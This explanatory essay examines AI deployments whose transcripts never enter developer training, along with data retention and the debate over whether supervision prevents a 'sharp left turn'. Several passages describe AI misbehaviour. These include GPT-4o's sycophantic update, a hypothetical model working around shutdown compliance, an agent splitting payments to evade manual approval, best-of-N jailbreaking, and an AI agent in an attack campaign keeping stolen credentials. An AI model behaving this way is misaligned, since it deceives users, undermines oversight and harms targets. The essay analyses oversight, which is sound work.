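# AI Deployments Whose Transcripts Never Reach the Developer's Training

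## How developers train on what users do, and why unseen use matters

AI developers improve their models partly by training on records of how people use them. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT for help with a letter, OpenAI keeps the conversation and may later train a newer model on it. But many conversations are never used for training. A business contract can forbid it, a user can opt out, or the model can run on a machine the developer cannot access. An *invisible deployment* is one whose transcripts are never used in the developer's training, even if the developer's own servers handle the traffic.

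Whether such deployments deserve attention depends on how training on use changes a model, and on a disagreement among people who study AI risk. Some expect AI systems to gain abilities faster than anyone can keep their aims in check, much as humans, on one account, outgrew the evolutionary process that produced them. Others reply that developers monitor and correct their models in a way that evolution never did.

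### Weights, deployments and transcripts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and code that uses them to produce text. Training sets the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses at the next word are close to random. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, and after millions of sentences, "right", "around" and "back" become likely guesses.

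*Post-training* follows this *pre-training*. Developers first train the model on good example answers so that it produces similar ones. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a scoring process rates them, and the weights shift so that answers like the high-rated ones become more likely.

*Deployment* means putting the finished model to work, and its weights stay fixed during ordinary use. If a customer corrects the model, the correction lasts for the rest of that conversation because its text remains part of the model's input. It doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless other software saved it. That software is the *harness*, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control flow around a model. A harness makes the model into an *agent*, a system that can search files, run programs and carry on for many steps without anyone typing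 in between.

A *transcript* is the record of one session, including the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. The *operator* runs a particular deployment, and may be the developer or a company the developer has never dealt with.

### From a session to a weight update

A person on an individual plan might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, edits one and runs the test, which fails. After another edit, the test passes, and the person clicks the thumbs-up.

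The developer first needs the transcript and permission to train on it. Permission is the default on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and users who object have to turn it off. If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, as it explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on the full environment it works in. The environment matters because a string of edits is hard to learn from without the files that the agent was editing.

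Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks users of its consumer plans whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it keeps new or resumed sessions of both kinds for five years if the user agrees, and for 30 days otherwise. Records can also include more than typed words. Google says its Gemini apps collect data such as screen content, the address of the page a user has open and the names of smart-home devices, though collecting data does not necessarily mean training on it.

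The next step is de-identification. Anthropic states in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it automatically separates permitted chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them. Developers then filter the data. Anthropic uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI filters its training data for personal information and removes duplicates, which lowers the risk that a model will repeat a passage word for word. After these steps, a model can still learn about repairing tests from the session.

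Then a person or a program has to judge quality. The thumbs-up is one such judgement, and the test result in the example is a more reliable one. A developer can also discard the agent's original answer, have a newer model attempt the same request several times, and score the new attempts. The model then learns from the developer's scores, and the user has supplied only the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores answers by combining several *reward signals*, which rate whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave) and liked by users. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

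Finally, the training program changes the model's weights to make better-rated responses more likely and worse-rated ones less likely. The change appears in a later version of the model and does not affect the session that prompted it. This whole process of collecting transcripts, selecting among them, and updating a later model's weights is the *training feedback loop*.

Anthropic may use conversations it flags for safety review to train models for the team that enforces its usage policy. A transcript can therefore help build a misuse detector without affecting the weights of the Claude that people talk to.

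Developers do not necessarily train on every transcript they have permission to use. OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in these notices how they select from the permitted transcripts, or what share they keep. A user who leaves the setting on cannot tell whether any of their conversations ever changed a model's weights.

### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

In at least one well-documented case, signals from users helped to change a model's behaviour for the worse. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was markedly *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

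The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.

OpenAI's account gives no formula, but a weighted sum with invented numbers shows how a useful signal such as user approval can favour flattery. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the frank reply scores higher. If approval makes up 40 per cent of the total, the frank reply gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering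 one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval counts for more than about 29 per cent. Reinforcement learning then repeats that preference across a vast number of prompts.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the evaluation and user results were good. It then watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a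 day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

The case is weaker evidence about the thumbs data alone than people sometimes suppose, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the new reward signal from the other changes. It is still good evidence that the feedback loop exists and has a real effect. It also complicates the idea that training on use corrects a model, since users' clicks probably helped push this one away from the behaviour its developer wanted. OpenAI reversed the change because it could see the traffic, disliked what it saw and had the power to replace the model everywhere at once.

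### What developers now disclose

European law has since made the practice easier to confirm. Developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market must publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the services that user data came from and the kinds of data involved.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers "No" to whether the company trained the model on users' interactions with that model, and "Yes" for interactions with its other products. The "No" is narrower than it might seem, because OpenAI names ChatGPT and Codex as sources, subject to opt-outs and privacy settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, answers "Yes" to both questions. It lists chats and coding sessions that users have allowed Anthropic to use or sent in as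 feedback, and says that Anthropic employees' work with unreleased models may also go into training. Google's summary for Gemma 4 likewise lists chats with the Gemini apps.

The dates in these documents suggest that the loop can turn quickly. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the European market on 3 September 2026, and some of its training data was as recent as 6 August. That date covers all training data, so the user transcripts may be older. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion *tokens* of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), but neither gives a figure for the part that came from users. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a new model's ability or character comes from user data.

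Anthropic told users in 2025 that their data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its detection of harmful content more accurate. OpenAI also gives both general capabilities and safety as reasons for using such data. The same transcripts can make a model more capable and better behaved, but a developer cannot use transcripts from an invisible deployment for either purpose.

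### The argument from evolution

The reason to worry about that second purpose comes from an argument that predates these disclosures. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that an AI system's capabilities would at some point begin to carry over to situations far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He predicted that its *alignment*, the fit between what the system pursues and what its makers intended, would not carry over. Soares called this the "sharp left turn".

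It is modeled on human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how well an individual's genes spread, including through relatives. It did so through hunger and sexual desire, which led to surviving children in the surroundings our ancestors lived in, but it never gave them the goal of spreading genes. Humans did not adopt that goal when they became able to reason about it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Meanwhile, their abilities grew far beyond anything selection had tested, and they reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

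Soares also offers a reason to expect a system's capabilities to improve without its goals improving too. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons are consistent with one another, as the rules of arithmetic are, so a system that improves tends to learn them. Nothing comparable leads it to adopt the goals its developers prefer. A team might train its AI to accept being switched off, see it comply in every test, and find after the turn that the compliance was a habit which the system now reasons its way around. On this view, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about later ones. Soares concedes that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may get no further warning, and describes the post as more a summary of a view than an argument for it.

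The reply that bears most directly on training and use is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023). Pope accepts that humans made a sudden jump but disputes the cause. Evolution works through two nested processes of *optimisation*, or repeated change towards whatever scores better. The outer process alters genes once a generation, and the inner one is learning within a lifetime. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, but human culture preserved some of it. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

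On this account the jump came from removing a peculiar bottleneck. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they put their computing power into training one large model directly and do not spend it on millions of short-lived learners whose knowledge they then delete. To get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately create an obvious inner optimiser whose own training objective makes no mention of human values;
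2. give that inner optimiser billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has;
3. let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer process.

A footnote to the third condition explains the comparison. Evolution does not intervene when an animal fails to learn behaviour that would serve its fitness. Natural selection does not correct a young ape that picks up a useless habit. At most, the ape leaves fewer descendants, and the genes of the next generation shift a little.

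Pope thinks AI could progress very quickly, either through AI systems doing AI research or through systems gathering new training data for themselves. Pope considers the second riskier because it allows odd feedback loops that could lead a system away from human values. But Pope expects developers to be able to experiment with both as they go, and expects most alignment techniques to keep working.

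Critics disputed both Pope's history and his conditions. Jan Kulveit objected in 2023 that animals could already pass on what they learn, for example by imitating their parents, so nobody understands the origin of human culture well enough to rely on Pope's explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argued that the third condition is too strict, because trouble can arise even with supervision if it is too weak to keep control. His example was that reproductive success has always constrained human culture without aligning it. Pope's list covers only a repeat of the human mechanism and leaves other routes to misalignment open, so the two positions are less opposed than they sound. Still, Mowshowitz makes a good point by treating supervision as a matter of degree.

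Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but finds Pope's account of culture incomplete because passing ideas on is only part of what made human knowledge grow. Byrnes argues that progress needs *generation* of new ideas, *selection* of those that work, and *open-ended accumulation*, in which new ideas build on the ones already selected. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell good ideas from bad, permanently discard the bad ones and build on the rest.

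Byrnes wrote that the AI models available to the public at the time did not have this combination to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but the discovery stayed in that conversation, and the model's permanent knowledge changed only when the developer trained it again. This judgement is the part of the essay most likely to become outdated, because it concerns how people had set the models up. A harness that saves notes, tested code or written procedures between sessions changes that set-up without changing the model's weights.

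Byrnes proposes a fable in place of evolution. A demigod called Ev carefully designs human beings, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, then leaves them alone until 2025 and is astonished by what they have come to want and do. The designs had worked in the conditions Ev tested, but the humans then changed those conditions by inventing things. Byrnes raises the objection that AI developers need not go away for 100,000 years, and grants that supervision in real time "really changes the mental image", but doubts whether humans will stay in the loop once AI systems can run the whole cycle of generation, selection and accumulation on their own.

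Much of this disagreement depends on supervision, which Pope and Byrnes both count as a real difference between evolution and AI development. Pope was writing about how developers train models. Training on transcripts is a natural extension of that argument, because a deployed system picks up some way of working, and the developer sees the record and adjusts the weights of the next version. Natural selection had no such record of what an ape had learned. But the developer has one only when the transcript comes back, which leaves open what happens in deployments where it doesn't.

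## What makes a deployment invisible to training

A developer can receive a transcript, store it and scan it for misuse without ever training on it. Privacy promises often blur these steps together, so it helps to ask about each one separately:

1. Does the developer process the text? It has to if the model runs on its own servers.
2. Does the developer store the text after answering?
3. Do automated systems scan it, for example for signs of fraud?
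4. Can the developer's staff read it?
5. Does the developer train on it?
6. Who holds the transcript? It may be the developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, the maker of the agent software, the customer, or several of them at once.

Only the fifth answer decides whether a deployment is invisible in the sense used here, but the others affect how easily that answer could change. A developer that has stored a transcript could train on it later if the terms or the user's settings changed, which is impossible if the developer never received the transcript.

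A deployment can be invisible to one developer's training but not another's, depending partly on who holds the transcript. Suppose a programmer uses one company's coding tool, which runs on another company's model. The tool's maker may see every edit and test result and whether the programmer kept the change, while the model's developer sees only the requests that reach its servers. If the tool's maker trains its own model on these sessions and the original developer does not, the deployment is invisible only to the original developer's training.

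The table lists the usual answers for six kinds of use. A customer's software sends requests to a model through an *API* (application programming interface). Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions.

| Kind of use | Developer processes? | Developer stores? | Automated scan? | Staff can read? | Developer trains? | Who holds the transcript |
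|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat, default settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some cases | It may | Developer |
| Consumer chat after opt-out | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some cases | Not on new chats, unless the user sends feedback | Developer |
| Ordinary API use | Yes | Usually, for a limited time | Yes | In some cases | Not unless the customer opts in | Developer for a time; customer if it keeps logs |
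| ZDR use | Yes | No, apart from exceptions | Possible while answering | Only in the exceptions | No | Customer, if it keeps logs |
| Use monitored in customer-held storage | Yes | No | Yes, in the customer's storage | Only as the contract allows | No | Customer |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | No | No | No | No | Not unless someone passes the transcript on | Operator or its cloud host |

### Monitoring without training, and training without monitoring

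The middle rows of the table cover deployments that the developer monitors but does not train on. If an API customer's agent starts probing other companies' networks, the developer's scanners may detect this, and staff may suspend the account. The developer can correct that deployment, but the session does not change the weights of the developer's next model.

A developer can also train on transcripts of sessions it never monitored. An operator might run an open-weight model on its own machines and publish its agent's logs, which the developer then collects along with other web pages and uses to train its next model. The developer could not have stopped that agent while it was running. Similarly, a conversation that a user has allowed a developer to train on can pass through automated filters into a training set without anyone reading it.

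A transcript counts as returning even if the developer has edited it, removed the names or kept only the user's request. A count of how many people asked about tax does not qualify, because it contains none of the steps a model could learn to imitate.

Under a strict reading, a deployment is visible if even one session reaches the developer. OpenAI, for example, does not train on API traffic by default, but customers can share some of it by giving feedback in the Playground, its web page for trying out models. A company that shares one session this way counts as visible even if OpenAI receives almost none of its traffic, so for most purposes the share of sessions that reach the developer is a more useful measure.

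Developers do not disclose which of the permitted transcripts they select for training, so outsiders rarely know what share is used. A count that includes only deployments where the developer lacks the transcript or has agreed not to train on it is therefore a minimum, because some of the remaining deployments will also have contributed nothing.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A quarrel among mathematicians in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to find out whether a developer trained on someone's work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

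Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, had collaborated privately on related equations for most of a year. They built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who study fluids driven by an outside force. Buckmaster (2026) says in a public statement that the pair used several language models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. A week later they had verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

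OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers had heard rumours that two of the Clay problems had been solved and wanted to try a new internal model that had been in training since 28 August. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, one group of about 10,000 agents working at once proved that a forced Navier–Stokes flow can blow up. During the attempt, OpenAI switched its agents to further-trained weights.

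Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI researchers on 6 September, before either side had published. He asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. They told him the model "did not look up user data". He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer. In a statement published the next day, he said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was accusing no one.

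In its announcement on 8 September, OpenAI drew the same distinction between access and training. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release or accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The following evening, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

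The two statements are compatible. The later denial goes back two months from 9 September, to early July, so it covers the August breakthrough, the most valuable material in the drafts. It doesn't cover the earlier months, when the pair were working through the literature and improving preliminary results, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. The quoted words give no reason for the certainty. Training data that ended before July would explain it, as would an account setting that barred training, but these explanations have different implications for the older drafts.

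### What the proofs can and cannot reveal

Buckmaster was suspicious partly because of the mathematics. He knew of hardly anyone else who was approaching the problem through a smooth outside force, and he did not think a model given only the problem statement would find that approach in a few days. When he heard that OpenAI's proof was "forced", he took it as a warning sign.

OpenAI's description of its method weakens that inference. The official problem statement has four versions, two of which (C and D) allow an outside force. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents, so some worked on the forced problem from the start. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Scientific American reports that the AI used the approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, which a model could have learned from their published papers.

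OpenAI also pointed out that its agents had solved a different version of the Euler problem, the one without any outside force, and that the proofs differ significantly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. This is decent evidence that the agents were not copying a draft, but weaker evidence that no draft had entered training, because training on a text can make a model more likely to try a technique from it without making the model able to reproduce the text.

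Both sides agree that the rumour prompted OpenAI's attempt. The programmer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps a company decide where to use its computing power. OpenAI learned this from people talking, and would have done so even if the pair had never used Codex.

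To show that the drafts influenced the model, someone would have to establish that OpenAI was allowed to train on the sessions, that its selection process kept them, that the version of the model that solved the problem was trained on them, and that this version would have done worse without them.

OpenAI could look for the first three in its own records, though de-identification makes the search harder. Once a developer has separated a chat from its account, it has to search for the chat's words instead of looking up the user. Some of those words may be missing if the developer kept the question but replaced the answer. Checking the fourth would require training the model again without the drafts and then repeating the attempt, which according to Axios cost millions of dollars the first time.

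The drafts could have influenced what a model learned about blow-up under a smooth force far more than their small share of the training data suggests, because few other texts discuss that subject. If a year of drafts came to 5 million tokens, they would make up one part in 2 million of a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had raised similar questions a few weeks earlier. On 1 August OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first known *non-sofic group*, an algebraic structure that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing closely related mathematics with ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the model could reach them while it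 worked. OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom believes the reply could be true only of the model's access to the chats, not of their use in training, and has asked OpenAI to disclose its basis.

Thom had turned off training on 29 June, but that did not settle his question, because OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations. He was surprised that Astra had taken the same route as his work with Gábor Kun when most researchers favoured another. However, he and Kun had published that work, so the model could have found the route without his chats. Thom has not claimed to have proof. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes his most useful point, that removing a name from a chat leaves the mathematical idea in it. De-identification therefore protects privacy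 much better than it protects unpublished work.

Whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of Codex was an invisible deployment depends on facts that neither side has published. Buckmaster said that he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but not which kind of account he had. By default, OpenAI may train on an individual's Codex sessions but not on a business customer's. It also does not train by default on the workspaces it gives scientists through *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Whether OpenAI could train on the drafts by default therefore depended on the account type, which the mathematicians may have chosen for its price or convenience.

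### Studies of use that train no model

Developers also study conversations without training on them, to learn how people use their models. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. A Claude model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language. Clio then groups similar conversations, and another model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups with too few people or conversations and arranges the rest into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

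Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. They also applied it to a million real conversations from Claude's free and paid consumer plans. Staff have used Clio to find misuse that looks harmless in any single chat, including a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results.

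Such a study can cover deployments that never reach training. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of a million API transcripts, which it does not train on by default, in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and firms use Claude. Customers handed the task over to the model in about 77 per cent of this business traffic, compared with about half of the conversations in the Claude app. By contrast, *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used automated classifiers to label messages but excluded users who had opted out of training.

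A deployment can be invisible to training even when the developer publishes statistics about it, because the developer cannot compute a weight update from the share of customers who automate their bookkeeping. Its staff would have to decide that bookkeeping mattered, write practice tasks and train on those, and the result would reflect their idea of bookkeeping more than what any customer's agent had learned to do. Clio's privacy rules also remove the rarest cases. If one company's agent finds an unusual way to do its work, the group it belongs to may be too small to appear, or the summary may mention only "invoice processing".

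### Two identical agents

To isolate the effect of the missing transcripts, suppose two firms use the same agent to pay their suppliers, with the same weights, harness and instructions. Only the first firm lets the developer train on its sessions. Each agent saves notes between sessions, and after six months both have noted that a certain supplier lists its prices before tax. Both have also noted that payments under £5,000 skip manual approval, so a larger payment goes through faster if the agent splits it up.

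The developer then releases a new model, and both firms switch to it. Because they receive the same weights, the second firm also benefits if the developer noticed the payment-splitting in the first firm's transcripts and trained against it. If the developer instead rewarded the agent for finishing quickly and so reinforced the payment-splitting, the second firm gets that behavior too. Refusing to share transcripts keeps a firm's sessions out of the next model's training, but the firm is still affected by what the developer learned elsewhere.

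The loss to the developer therefore depends on how much the unseen sessions differ from the ones it can use. Suppose agents split payments in 1 session in 1,000, and the developer can train on 200,000 of a million sessions. If the trick is equally common everywhere, the developer can expect about 200 examples, which is probably enough to notice and correct it even with four-fifths of the sessions missing. But if the trick works only with one kind of payment software, and every firm with that software has refused training, the developer gets no examples. It would also miss useful discoveries made only at such firms, which would stay in those firms' notes.

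The notes also remain when the model is replaced. Both new agents start work by reading what their predecessors wrote, including the advice about approvals. If the developer had received the first firm's transcripts, it could have tested the new model on that advice and trained it to refuse. Without them, it could still have trained the model to respect approval rules in general, but it would not have known to check whether the model still respects them after reading six months of notes recommending the opposite.

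## Business contracts that keep transcripts out of training

Model developers normally leave business customers' transcripts out of training without being asked. OpenAI trains on enterprise data only when a customer explicitly opts in, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic makes the same commitment in its September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and states that it has never done otherwise. Google and Microsoft had set a similar default for their cloud customers by 2025.

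This default applies only to training, and other terms govern storage. Providers usually keep business transcripts for a limited time to check for abuse. According to ConductAtlas, a service that uses a language model to summarise companies' terms, OpenAI keeps API transcripts for 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. During those 30 days, a small group of authorised OpenAI employees can read the transcripts for specified reasons.

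Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when a company buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google processes the data. Any stored transcripts stay with that cloud company rather than Anthropic.

### Who can get zero data retention

Some customers can't accept even a month of storage, such as a hospital or bank that has promised its clients that no outside firm will keep their records. Providers offer zero data retention (ZDR) for such customers, but not to everyone who asks. Anthropic grants it to some enterprise API customers after an approval process, and its staff turn it on separately for each account a company opens. OpenAI also limits it to eligible API customers. People on individual ChatGPT plans, including paid ones, can't get it and have to rely on their privacy settings.

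ZDR also covers fewer products than customers might expect. At Anthropic it applies to the basic API and to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when a business uses it under a suitable contract. It doesn't apply to the ordinary chat window in Claude's business plans, so an engineer's browser chats can remain on Anthropic's servers even if the same engineer's terminal sessions aren't kept after each answer.

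Some features can't work unless the provider stores something. The table shows what Anthropic keeps when a ZDR customer uses them.

| Feature | What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API messages | Nothing | – |
| Memory tool, which lets an agent save notes | Nothing, because the notes stay in the customer's storage | – |
| Prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing repeated text | Numerical representations and hashes of the text, held in memory | Until the cache expires |
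| Structured outputs, which force answers into a set format | The format definition | Up to 24 hours after last use |
| Batch processing | The submitted jobs | 29 days |
| Code execution on Anthropic's servers | Data in the agent's workspace | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | The files | Until the customer deletes them |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |

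OpenAI's arrangement has similar gaps. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* lists stored conversations, files, batches, videos and *vector stores* (collections of documents that a model can search) among the features with their own storage rules. Neither company's promise covers outside services that an agent contacts.

Using one of these features doesn't give Anthropic permission to train on the customer's data, because its no-training rule also covers the data it stores for them. The table also shows where an agent's experience is stored. If a company runs its own agent and lets it save notes through the memory tool, Anthropic processes each request but keeps neither the request nor the notes. The agent can build up months of working knowledge that exists only on the customer's machines. If Anthropic hosts the agent instead, it has the full transcripts and would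 need only the customer's permission to train on them.

### What providers keep anyway

A ZDR agreement has exceptions for misuse and legal requirements. When Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that rate each request, even when it discards the request. OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Its staff review these images by hand.

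Providers can also withdraw ZDR for particular models. OpenAI reserves the right to do this for specific customers with prior written notice. Anthropic did this for nearly all of its customers in June 2026.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. From that day, Anthropic required every customer using either version to let it store their transcripts for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Most customers noticed no difference because Anthropic was already storing their transcripts. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements had to accept storage for at least part of their work or stay with older models.

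Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Any single variation may look like an oddly worded question. Spying and extortion campaigns can be even harder to spot, because the attacker may split the work into tasks that are each harmless on their own.

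A provider that looks at requests one at a time can miss an attacker it could identify by looking at them together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one attacker for every 100,000 ordinary customers, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary customer to ask a certain kind of technical question. One such question changes the odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, which is no reason to suspend an account, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests never has more evidence than that. If the questions are independent, each further question doubles the odds again. After 20 questions, the odds have risen by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and the account is roughly ten times more likely to belong to an attacker than to an ordinary customer.

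In this example the provider could keep only a running score for each account and delete the text. Real cases are harder because a request may look suspicious only after a later one. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A provider can't score the first question properly until it has seen the second, so the first question's text, or at least a detailed description of it, must be stored until then.

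The evidence since June mostly supports Anthropic on this point. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from the company's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI, a competitor with a commercial reason to disagree, also concluded that checking each interaction separately misses some serious risks. The two companies differed over whether the provider itself had to hold the text.

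Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that a consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Fortune that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction".

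Under the rule, Anthropic still needed a customer's permission to train, as it had before June. The customers' objections still made sense, because stored text can leak or come up in a lawsuit, and many of these firms had told their own clients that no stored copy existed. Stored text could also be used for training later if the terms change.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI took advantage of the complaints by announcing on 19 August that it would keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. OpenAI began rolling the system out to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an analysis by the consulting firm Convective. Customers who combine the system with ZDR have to set up their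 own storage for it.

Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide makes it possible to follow a request through the system:

1. The model answers the request, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response.
3. It writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where the customer must leave it for 30 days.
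4. OpenAI keeps an index entry that records where the copy is, but not the copy itself.
5. Automated systems compare related records. If they find a pattern, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, while the customer receives the full alert.

Customers can manage their own encryption keys, in which case OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. OpenAI may suspend an account because of an alert even though its staff can't read the content that triggered it. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can check its own records and decide whether to send OpenAI the relevant text in an appeal.

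"Zero retention" is a slightly odd name, since somebody now holds up to 30 days of selected prompts and responses. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia made this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), arguing that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it keeps some record. In his view, zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

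OpenAI also has a version called Private Retention, which stores encrypted records on OpenAI's servers and lets the customer control the keys. OpenAI uses it as the fallback when it declares a model ineligible for ZDR. Customers who choose OpenAI because of its August promise may therefore find that a future model comes with storage at OpenAI, though its staff can't read the stored records.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

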